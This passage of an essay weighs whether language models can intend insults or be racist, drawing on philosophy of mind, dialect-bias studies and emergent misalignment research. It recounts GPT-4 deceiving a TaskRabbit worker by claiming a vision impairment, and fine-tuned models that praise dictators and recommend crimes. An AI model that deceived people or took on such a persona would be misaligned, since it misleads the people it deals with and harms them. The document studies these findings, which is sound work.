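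An insult also needs a communicative intention, since the speaker wants the target to recognise what he is doing. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, described such intentions as fairly definite, stable over time and consistent with a person's other aims and beliefs. They are also often nested, as when a lecturer intends to teach the students something and, as part of that, to explain one objection to utilitarianism. Millière and Buckner thought models probably lacked intentions of this kind. A model will give accurate facts about birds if a user asks it to answer as a scientist, but may claim that birds are robots if asked to answer as a conspiracy theorist.

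In one example, a model ends a paragraph about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position." Either the company or the executive could have been in the strong position. We could ask a human writer which was meant, but with a model there may be no fact of the matter. The same problem arises with a remark like "These people never change", which can be fond or contemptuous. If nothing in the model determines which, the model meant neither, so a reader who takes offence has not mistaken a fond remark for a contemptuous one.

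As part of that argument, Millière and Buckner wrote in 2024 that language models lacked the human capacity for long-term planning. That claim is difficult to maintain now that coding agents make plans and revise them over many steps. Even in 2024, Millière and Buckner allowed that models might have something like communicative intentions in a limited sense, with an example from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4.

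In one of those tests, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It had access to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked a worker there to solve the puzzle. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and added that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

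This is much better evidence of intent than a racist sentence on its own. GPT-4 described an effect on a particular person, then wrote a sentence suited to producing it. For an insult, the corresponding evidence would be a model writing in its reasoning that a user is sensitive about his accent and that mocking it would hurt him, then mocking it in its reply. But Millière and Buckner caution that the goal of solving the puzzle came entirely from people, and that this is a single anecdote about a system that outsiders could not examine. We would also need to know that the written reasoning helped produce the excuse.

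According to the 2026 survey, Nuhu Osman Attah argued in a 2025 paper that language models can have communicative intentions if we define them by their function and drop some of Grice's more demanding conditions. David Chalmers, also in 2025, proposed looking for "generalized" attitudes inside models, which would resemble human beliefs and desires without sharing all their features. With an approach like his, we could ask which parts of an intention to insult a model has. For instance, it might have a representation of the target and a plan, but nothing like satisfaction when the remark hurts.

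### The network, the persona and the conversation

People who ask what "the model" intends may mean the trained network, whose numerical weights normally stay fixed after training; a persona, such as a courteous assistant or a rude one; or a single conversation, in which the network processes one particular text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that lasting representations would be in the weights and temporary ones in the activity a prompt triggers. If so, enduring contempt for a group would have to be a feature of the network, while the intent to insult one user could arise and end within a single conversation.

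Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in "Role play with large language models" (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. They used the game of twenty questions to show how this differs from having already decided on an answer. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot need not have settled on one. If the user has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

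A grudge could be just as indefinite. Suppose a persona has been sneering at Ethiopia and the user asks why. In one version of the reply, the persona might say it had a bad holiday there, and in another, that it lost money to an Ethiopian business partner. Both explanations fit the sneering, and there need not be a fact about which grudge caused it. We would expect a person's reason to have existed before the question was asked.

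On the role-play account, a model that writes "I despise them" is like an actor, except that an actor also has opinions of his own. Shanahan and his colleagues saw no such opinions behind a chatbot's characters. They thought the role play could still cause harm, since a system that plays a vengeful character and can send emails may do what a vengeful person would do.

The comparison with acting becomes weaker as a persona becomes more constant. Iago's contempt for Othello is part of a fixed text, and the people he deceives are as fictional as he is. A company's assistant responds to actual users and keeps much the same character across millions of conversations. If an actor stayed in one role all his life and insulted the people he met, we might stop calling it a role. Dispositionalists would have the least trouble attributing attitudes to a persona this constant, since its dispositions would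 be as stable as many people's. They would still have to check whether it was disposed to insult people.

Andreas explains how a network could produce such characters. The people who wrote its training text had beliefs and aims that affected what they wrote. A network can better predict the rest of a document if it infers what sort of author probably wrote the beginning. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text they generate the way an author's own mental states would.

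His simplest demonstration is an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author, and nothing in it identifies the author's type. But the statements themselves give the type away. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. A type O author will then begin with five statements from set A only about once in 32 articles, whereas a type A author always does. If there are as many authors of one type as of the other, an article that begins this way has a probability of

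1 / (1 + 1/32) = 32/33

or about 97 percent, of being by a type A author.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Of the new articles it generated, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with type B, and the rest only with type O. A simple test on the network's internal state after the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for type A articles, 89 percent of the network's statements were of type A. He concluded that the network as a whole clearly isn't an agent with communicative intentions, because its articles contradict each other. It can, however, imitate an agent within a single article.

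Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which the same thing happened with real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it any star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units, now known as the sentiment neuron, predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

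The sentiment neuron represents the attitude a reviewer would have, much as an actor keeps track of how angry his character is. A representationalist might call the neuron itself an attitude, since it represents dislike and causes the text to express dislike. But it isn't affected by what happens to the product under review or by the review's effect on readers. Andreas says that in contexts where models imitate agents successfully, they have beliefs and goals in the same sense as software that plans a robot's movements. Someone who denies that such software has goals will also deny that models have them. Later experiments on personas inside much larger models pose the same problem of distinguishing an attitude the model represents from one it has.

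### A speech and its rebuttal

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a speech in which a mayor demands that Ethiopians leave the city, and the model writes a vicious one. The novelist then asks for a reply by the mayor's rival, and the model writes a warm defence of the city's Ethiopians. The model's weights are the same for both speeches, and only the text it has to continue has changed.

If the mayor's speech were reason to attribute contempt to the network, the rival's would be reason to attribute respect to it. On Andreas's account, the network's internal state represents a contemptuous speaker during the first speech and an indignant one during the second, and neither state controls what it writes once the request changes. An interpretationist would explain both speeches by a single aim, which is to help the novelist. The mayor's contempt for Ethiopians belongs to a fictional character,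 as Iago's contempt for Othello does. If the conversation as a whole has an intention, it is to provide two convincing speeches. The first requires insulting words, but they aren't aimed at anyone in the conversation.

Suppose instead that the user is an Ethiopian woman who asks for help finding a flat, and the model responds with the same vicious speech. When she asks for the other side, it produces the same warm defence. The words are the same, but helping the user no longer explains the first speech. The defence also does much less to excuse that speech than before, because it came only on request, and a bigot in a debating society can argue for either side.

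Generating the reply to her first message a hundred times would help. If one reply in a hundred attacked Ethiopians, the speech might have resulted from an unlucky early word that later words stayed consistent with. If ninety did, the network would have a strong tendency to attack them in response to that message. To find out whether the tendency is directed at insulting her, we would have to change the prompt so that such an attack would no longer insult her. We could add that she finds such speeches funny and is hurt only by being ignored, and see whether the replies become curt.

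## What it would take for a model to be racist

A model could also harm the Ethiopian woman looking for a flat without producing any offensive text. Suppose a letting agency has a language model rank its applicants, and the model regularly puts Black applicants below white ones with the same income and references. Nobody at the agency asked for this. Some people would call the model racist without asking whether it intended anything. Others would say that a ranking program can be inaccurate but not racist. They could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what racism is.

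### Belief, ill will and conduct

Philosophers who write about racism have mostly asked what makes a person racist. In *Am I a Racist?*, Levy (2016) groups their answers by whether they focus on beliefs, feelings or behaviour.

In his early work, Kwame Anthony Appiah held that racists believe races exist and matter morally, and irrationally resist evidence against these beliefs. On that view, the agency's model is racist only if it has beliefs, and the accounts of attitudes differ on whether it does.

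Jorge Garcia thinks racism is a matter of the will. He takes its core to be hatred or ill will towards people on account of their assigned race, and he counts indifference to their welfare as a less central form. It is hard to attribute even indifference to a model, because only something capable of caring about people can disregard them. A follower of Garcia could still call the model racist in a derivative sense. Garcia thinks racist people can infect an institution with their racism, and the people who wrote a model's training text might infect the model in the same way.

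The historian George Fredrickson holds that racism exists only when one group dominates, excludes or tries to eliminate another because of differences it regards as racial. By that definition, the agency's model would be a means by which people exclude others. A simpler behavioural view counts anything disposed to discriminate by race as racist, and the model clearly meets that standard.

People who reject the label "racist" for a model can still object to the rankings. Lawrence Blum reserves "racism" for feeling antipathy towards a racial group or treating it as inferior. In *Varieties of Racial Ills*, a chapter of his 2002 book *"I'm Not a Racist, But..."*, he argues that much of what people call racist is something else.

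Levy asks about people who sincerely believe in racial equality but show bias in psychological tests. In the best-known test, people sort faces and words with two keys. Most white Americans are faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. Levy himself shows a moderate bias on this test.

Levy argues that such implicit attitudes lie somewhere between beliefs and associations. One experiment suggests that they are not quite beliefs. People learned that members of one invented group mostly behaved well and members of another mostly behaved badly. When the researchers then told them that the two groups had been mixed up, their stated opinions reversed but their implicit attitudes stayed the same. Implicit attitudes are not mere associations either. People will pay extra for a celebrity's sweater, but less if someone has washed it since, even though they associate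 washing with good things.

Their influence on behaviour is limited. One review found that scores on the test explained only 2.2 percent of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and the correlation reported in a rival review corresponds to about 5.6 percent. Levy takes both reviews to show that explicit attitudes predict behaviour far better, although the rival review found that the test better predicted how Black and white people treat each other. Levy adds that a small effect could still produce thousands of acts of discrimination a day against the roughly 38 million Black people in the United States. The feelings the tests suggest are mild anxiety or disgust, which, unlike hatred, can coexist with wishing someone well.

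On all three views, Levy answers with a firm "no" because of his explicit attitudes and a tentative "yes" because of his bias. The "no" depends on his actually holding egalitarian beliefs that govern most of what he does. If a model writes that all races are equal, that alone doesn't show that it believes this or that the sentence influences its rankings. We would have to show both before excusing the model as Levy partly excuses himself. The tentative "yes" is also conditional, because Levy's biases belong to someone with beliefs and feelings.

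### Attitudes that distort

*Putting Racism Back in the Head* (Scott, 2025) defends a newer version of the idea that racism is a defect in how people think. On this view, how racist someone is depends only on the number and significance of their biasing attitudes about racial groups. Such an attitude must represent the group in some way and distort other attitudes the person forms about racial groups. Fear and hatred can qualify as well as belief. So can a belief formed reasonably from bad evidence, for example by someone in an isolated community where everyone he trusts is racist.

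Scott tests Garcia's view with the example of a boxing coach who believes that Black men are disposed to violence and admires them for it. The coach is especially warm to Black teenagers at his gym. He seems racist even though he wishes them well, which is a problem for that view.

Another of Scott's examples shows the problem with judging people by results alone. A nervous white cyclist keeps swerving into pedestrians, and because he lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood, everyone he has hit is Black. He may be reckless, but he isn't racist, because he would have hit just as many white people in a white neighbourhood.

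We can test the letting agency's model by changing only an applicant's race. If the ranking changes, something in the model responds to race, which isn't true of the cyclist. It is less clear whether that something is an attitude. Scott doesn't insist on a demanding notion of representation, and it may be enough that we can assess a state as accurate or inaccurate. A model's association between Black applicants and unpaid rent might meet that standard.

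But Scott thinks we judge algorithms and people by different standards. If an algorithm has racially biased effects, "this is all that need interest us". We look at people's attitudes because they are thinking, feeling beings, and judging them only by what they produce would come close to treating them as mere means. The agency's model is racist by the standard for algorithms, but we would have to decide whether it thinks before we could apply the standard for people.

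Scott also separates the attitudes that make someone racist from signs that someone probably has them, which *Racist perception* (2026) calls "racist tells." Scott counts certain uses of slurs among these tells. A tell is useful only if it usually accompanies racist attitudes. We know from experience that people who use a slur in earnest tend to have such attitudes, but we have no comparable experience with language models. Someone who treats a model's slur as a tell is therefore relying on a rule learned from people.

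### Racism without a racist

Other theories don't require anyone to have a racist attitude. Salem Press' *Psychology & Behavioral Health* uses "institutional racism" for policies that don't mention race but affect races differently. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, uses "systemic racism" more broadly for policies, practices and social structures that disadvantage some racial groups.

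On these definitions, the letting agency's use of the model is racist even if the model has no mind. We are judging how the agency chooses tenants, and the model is one part of that process. If the agency instead took applicants in the order they applied, the model would no longer contribute to a racist practice, although nothing inside it would have changed.

Joshua Glasgow wants a single account of racism that covers both people and institutions, and he identifies racism with disrespect. He thinks an act can be disrespectful without a disrespectful attitude behind it. His example is a child who copies his brother's rude gesture without knowing what it means. A slur from a model with no attitudes would be a similar case. Scott objects that the child has only broken a rule of etiquette, and the same could be said of the model.

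### Bias as a number

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, starts from a definition of bias that mentions neither race nor minds. A system is biased to the extent that its prior expectations outweigh the particulars of the case. Let P(o) be the probability of an output before the system takes account of the input, and P(o | a) its probability given input a. The bias is

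B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the input has moved the probabilities. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of

P(o | a) × log₂(P(o | a) / P(o))

Suppose two programs each reject 70 percent of applicants for flats, and both receive an excellent application. The first program's probability of rejecting that applicant falls to 60 percent, and the second's to 20 percent. The divergences are about 0.03 and 0.77 bits, so the first program has a bias of about 31 and the second a bias of 1.3. The first program's bias is higher because the application hardly changed its probability of rejection.

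The definition applies to anything that turns inputs into outputs. A kitchen scale that shows 200 grams whatever is on it has a divergence of zero and therefore infinite bias. A doctor who assumes during an epidemic that a feverish patient has flu is also biased, but sensibly, and Resnik stresses that bias in this sense can be harmless or even useful. We therefore can't tell from a high B whether a system is prejudiced, has a reasonable expectation, or is miscalibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often things happen. A program that misjudges Black applicants because its data included too few of them could have the same B as a landlord who misjudges them out of contempt.

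B can also be low for an obvious racist. Suppose half of a landlord's applicants are Black, and he rejects all of them and accepts everyone else. His answer depends entirely on the input, so the divergence is one bit and his bias is only 1, lower than either program's.

Resnik gives a separate definition of harmful bias to deal with such cases. It compares the output probabilities given all the information with those given only the information that is acceptable to use, which would exclude race. The preprint's formula also inverts the divergence between the two, so a landlord who ignored race would have infinite harmful bias. Resnik's explanation calls for the divergence itself. With that correction, the racist landlord has one bit of harmful bias and the landlord who ignores race has none.

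The formula can't determine which information is acceptable. Nurses in America today work in healthcare, often wear blue at work and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. But it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely than a man in a suit to be a nurse. Resnik argues that training on text gives a model no basis for separating these three facts, and concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. During post-training, people can mark down answers that use the wrong kind of fact, but Resnik argues that better answers to direct questions don't show that the underlying bias has gone, and cites an experiment on dialect.

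### Two dialects, one meaning

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment. The researchers tested 12 models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives. They never mentioned race. They repeated the tests with tweets that didn't match in meaning, and got similar results overall.

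The adjectives came from studies, the first in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that people most associated with African Americans in 1933 and 1951. They were also among the five that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three older families of models, associated most strongly with African American English. The models' associations were even less favourable than people's were in 1933, according to crowdsourced ratings of the adjectives.

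Hofmann and colleagues then tested whether dialect affected the models' decisions about jobs and criminal trials. The occupations that the models associated most strongly with Standard American English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree. Those they associated most strongly with African American English included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English.

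When the researchers instead asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models post-trained with human feedback, produced only positive stereotypes, such as "brilliant". To see what post-training had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

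| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the one in the second is not. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism and train against it because it is widely known, but that common training sets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach models to treat dialects equally. The comparison involves only one pair of models, so other differences between them may have contributed.

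An obvious alternative explanation is miscalibration, meaning that models might handle African American English badly because they have seen so little of it. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training sets. But in the Nature study, larger models predicted text in the dialect better and showed more covert prejudice, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity were the cause. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts full of errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't adequately explain the results.

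### Later models

The models in that study are now old, but researchers have found similar effects in later ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series. All three had gone through post-training, but none was among the leading models of 2026. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The tweets in African American English received lower ratings for intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher ones for aggression.

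The gap grew when a model rated both versions of a tweet side by side. An employer who asks a model to compare two candidates could therefore get a more biased result than tests of single texts suggest. Results for other versions of Llama were less consistent.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the gap even wider. Kondapally and colleagues think this contradicts the earlier study, but the two experiments may not conflict. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing a text, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet the model was rating and also asked it to rate the tweet's content. Rating a tweet as poorly articulated is a milder judgement than calling its author stupid.

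Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons. Post-training in the earlier study also changed responses to one kind of prompt more than to another.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, studied judgements related to housing, a setting close to the letting agency case. They compared Standard American English with African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found covert bias related to both the speakers' racial identity and the prestige of the variety, so a Nigerian applicant's English could count against her in more than one way. They warn that an audit of only the text a model generates can miss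 this bias.

### Is a model with these biases racist?

Someone who defines racism by conduct could call the models in the Nature study racist without knowing anything else about them, because changing the dialect changed their verdicts. The defendants were hypothetical, but on this view a disposition to discriminate is enough. The institutional definitions require that people actually be put at a disadvantage, and a biased model that nobody uses doesn't do that. If a court or an employer relied on a biased model, that practice would meet those definitions.

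For someone who defines racism by belief, the models resemble Levy's well-meaning people, since their direct statements conflict with their associations. Levy firmly denies that such people are racist because he thinks their explicit attitudes predict most of what they do. We can't tell from the trials whether a model's egalitarian statements predict its behavior as well, because the only evidence in each case was a single tweet. This limit is a little like the time pressure in the test Levy took, which gives explicit attitudes less chance to affect the answers. The effect of dialect might shrink with a full case file. Bias grew in side-by-side comparisons, which is a reason not to assume that it would shrink, although those comparisons added another tweet, not evidence about a case.

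Garcia would find little evidence here of racism in his primary sense. Assigning a low probability to "professor" is not the same as wishing that someone would fail. He also denies that even a person is racist because of implicit bias, which he describes as a mere association of concepts that involves no stance against a race. Levy thinks this description is wrong about people's biases, but it might be true of a model's.

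On Scott's view, it matters that the prompts used a dialect without naming a race. Scott would not excuse a man who says he has nothing against Indians, only against people who eat strong-smelling curry, worship too many gods and speak with an accent. The models' associations similarly seem to be about race, since they match old stereotypes of African Americans and tests with other non-standard English gave different results. The biased decisions are enough to make the models racist by the standard for algorithms, but the standard for people also requires the associations to be attitudes.

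Resnik's corrected measure of harmful bias would be above zero for these models if we agree that dialect is unacceptable information to use in deciding whether to convict someone. The number would be the same whether the bias came from hostility or from patterns in old text.

Hofmann and colleagues describe their results in terms closer to hostility, writing that human feedback hides "racist attitudes" and that the models maintain their racism "on a deeper level". If a person praises a group in public and insults it in private, we have good reason to take the private remarks as sincere, because he has a motive to be polite in public. The experiments give no such reason to treat one set of a model's answers as its real opinion. "Brilliant" and "lazy" both come from probabilities that the same network computes in response to different prompts.

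## What would count as evidence of intent, and what the experiments show

A model may call African Americans "brilliant" in one answer and associate their dialect with "lazy" in another. Both answers are evidence about the model, and we can weigh them by the rule we applied to the Scrabble tiles. An observation supports intent to the extent that it is more likely if the model has the intent than if it does not.

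### One slur and a set of tests

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | intent) / P(observation | no intent)

In the earlier invented example, the fraction is 3 and the odds of hostility start at 1 to 99. One slur raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent.

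Suppose "hostile" now means that the model intends to insult a particular group, and that researchers run four tests. These probabilities are also invented.

| Result | Hostile model | Any other model | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insults continue when the prompt has different wording | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| They continue when the model writes as someone else | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| The model's decisions also disadvantage the group | 60% | 20% | 3 |
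| The model finds another way to insult when a filter blocks the first | 50% | 5% | 10 |

If all four results occur, they multiply the odds by 3 × 8 × 3 × 10, or 720. Combined with the slur, they bring the odds to 2,160 to 99, a probability of about 96 percent. If the insults survive rewording but the other three results do not occur, each missing result lowers the odds. For example, a hostile model has a 20 percent chance of dropping the insults when it writes as someone else, and any other model has a 90 percent chance, so dropping them multiplies the odds by about 0.22. The final probability is then about half a percent, lower than it was before anyone saw the slur.

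Multiplying the fractions assumes that the results are independent, which they may not be. Training could leave a model with a fixed habit of abusing the group that would appear in any wording, under any persona and in its decisions. Suppose every non-hostile model that kept up its insults under a new persona also passed the rewording and decision tests. All three results would then have a probability of 10 percent for a non-hostile model and about 43 percent for a hostile one. Their combined fraction would be about 4 instead of 72, and the final probability would drop from 96 to 57 percent.

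The conclusion also depends on the odds a person starts with. Someone who agrees with Searle that no program could intend anything starts with odds of zero, and multiplying zero by 720 still gives zero, so these tests can persuade only people who think a model might have an intent.

### What each test would show

If a slur appears with one wording of a prompt and disappears with most others, the wording is the likeliest explanation. If the slur persists across rewordings, the tendency belongs to the network, though it may be only an association, like the one GPT-3 made between Muslims and violence. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) applies a careful test of this kind to medical decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers paraphrased the phrases that bear on values in each case, changing between 20 and 100 percent of the words, and counted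 how often a model departed from its usual decision. They also reran the original wording to measure how often the decision changes by chance, and reversed the patient's wishes to measure how often it changes when the meaning does. A test for hostility could likewise repeat one prompt many times and then name a different group in it.

Changing the persona can help show whether contempt comes from the network or from the character it is writing. If an assistant insults Ethiopians but stops when the user asks it to write as a nurse, the contempt probably belongs to the assistant character. If it also insults them unprompted when writing as a nurse, a chess coach and a historian, the role no longer explains the insults.

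Decisions can be stronger evidence than remarks because they are further from the phrases in the training text. In the dialect study, the models gave harsher verdicts as well as unfavourable adjectives, so the association affected more than descriptions. But the same association can produce both without any intent. If a model's decisions were fair, we would have reason to think its insults were only a manner of writing.

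The most direct test of an aim, and the one dispositionalists would suggest, is to block a slur and see whether the model finds another way to insult. A model that only tends to produce the word should stop insulting when the word is unavailable. The way agents in 2026 carry out multi-step tasks is stronger evidence of aims than any single sentence.

Researchers can also look inside the network for a pattern of activity that accompanies insults, then strengthen or weaken it. If the insults increase and decrease with the pattern, it helps cause them. Changing the sentiment neuron in this way made generated reviews favourable or unfavourable, so a causal link isn't enough to show intent. We would also have to know whose attitude the pattern represents.

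Finally, anyone can ask the model what it intended, but its answer is weak evidence because it comes from the same process as the offensive text. The training data contains many people's descriptions of themselves, and post-training rewards the model for being courteous and describing itself as well-meaning. We would expect a model to say "I have nothing against Ethiopians" whether it had no attitudes, respected Ethiopians or had been trained to hide its contempt.

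### Arguing both sides

In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) had eight models, including GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, write one argument that a social media post was sexist and another that the same post was not. They used 2,140 posts that annotators had classed as sexist in indirect ways, such as through stereotypes, backhanded compliments or support for unfair treatment. They prompted the models to use six moral values in their arguments: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

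All eight models did both. One post advised a man not to get too invested in women because they are "accessories". LLaMA-2 defended the post by writing that the phrase recognises women's "value and worth as human beings". Human raters checked 600 pairs of arguments and found 89 to 99 percent of the defences very comprehensible, depending on the model. The models even defended posts they had classified as sexist.

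The moral values in the models' arguments often changed with the side they argued. GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr relied mostly on care and equality when criticising a post, and more on proportionality, loyalty and authority when defending one. Mistral used authority for both. Its criticism in one case was that a post denied a woman's authority over her own life, and its defence in another was that the writer had a right to make his own decisions.

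This is good evidence that we can't infer a sexist attitude from a sexist argument. It is weaker evidence that the models had no attitude, because we would expect an obedient model to comply whether or not it had a view. Guo and colleagues write that language models have no inherent values, but their hypothesis assumes this and their results don't test it.

When GPT-4 graded all the arguments, it gave the defences lower marks than the criticisms. This probably has more to do with the task than with any conviction that led the models to put less effort into the defences. Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison on posts that were not sexist and found that it was still easier to argue that they were.

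In early tests, Claude-2 declined to defend the posts, which the researchers attribute to Anthropic's efforts to train it not to produce sexist and racist text. A refusal like that is more stable than the other models' arguments, but it doesn't show whether the model disapproves of sexism or has only learned not to write such things.

### Opinions that move without a request

A change in a model's opinion is more telling when nobody asked for a different one. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) studied the value preferences that models express in responses of different lengths, using two existing sets of questions, DailyDilemmas and OpinionQA. It found inconsistencies across uses and domains, and recommended that developers be cautious about putting such models in products where users ask about values. A person may explain an opinion better in an essay than in one line, but we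 would expect the opinion to be the same.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer political questions as various personas. For 20,000 of the persona descriptions, the researchers changed only the order of the answer options, which ranged from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They describe models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as sensitive to the order and models with at least 70 billion as robust to it. An answer that depends on the order of the options is hardly an opinion. The results for larger models suggest that some of this instability is a defect of small models, so it can't show that language models in general are incapable of settled views. But a large model that answers consistently as a given persona may only be good at staying in character.

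The assistant persona can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to their default assistant character, and called a model's position along it "somewhat fragile". Users can push a model away from that character with deliberate prompts, and it can also drift in certain ordinary conversations. An opinion the assistant gives at the start of such a conversation might be gone by the end, even if nobody argued against it.

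A model with a lasting hostile attitude should behave more consistently than this. Such findings make it less likely that the models tested have such an attitude, but they don't count against an intent that lasts only for one conversation.

### From insecure code to hateful answers

An experiment with computer code gave much better evidence that something general can underlie offensive text. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported it in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. Betley told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it was a "totally accidental finding". The team had wanted to study models that write insecure code, which hackers can exploit.

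Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned several models, meaning they trained finished models a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The researchers then asked the models about subjects unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models praised dictators and recommended crimes. An expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* was surprised that they "suddenly also become murderous and homophobic". The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

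The models didn't always behave this way. Nadaf gives a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and his colleagues selected, and 6 percent on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how general the effect was. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

Two controls help to explain it. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so the cause wasn't simply more training on code. Other models, fine-tuned on the same insecure code but with requests that presented it as material for a security course, showed little of the misalignment. If the flaws in the code had simply damaged the models, the course material should have damaged them as well. The two sets of insecure code examples differed in the apparent reason for writing the code. Flawed code helps a student who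 asked for it, but giving it to an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious.

This fits Andreas's idea that a network predicts text better by inferring what sort of author wrote it. A malicious author is more likely to give flawed answers, so fine-tuning on them could make the network write more like a malicious author on every subject.

Nadaf's experiments give reason for caution about the security-course control. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on both sets of code and had another model grade 400 answers from each version. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the versions trained on the course material did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, which if anything reverses the original result. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training. In 69 percent of groups of test prompts, that step raised the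 probability of misaligned answers more for insecure code than for the same code presented as course material. But training on harmless chat raised it more than either, so the framing is only one of several influences.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect without code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They defined misalignment as showing malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested the copies with 44 prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. A copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting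 a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Every set of wrong answers led to misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

Safety training didn't explain the effect either. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the results were similar.

By the rule of evidence, these results count heavily against the idea that an offensive answer is always just a copied phrase. Answers about brake pads don't mention robbing banks, so we wouldn't expect a program that only repeated its latest examples to recommend it. Something that affects answers on many subjects must have changed.

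### Villains in the training text

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks a model's internal activity into components, called features, that people can often interpret. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each active on only a small share of text. They compared GPT-4o before and after it learned the wrong answers and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most. Then they added each of these features to the original model's activity while it wrote, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

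They named the strongest one "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them give fewer. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code, but not after training on bad legal information. Steering a model this way is crude, because the answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength to keep incoherent answers to at most 10 percent.

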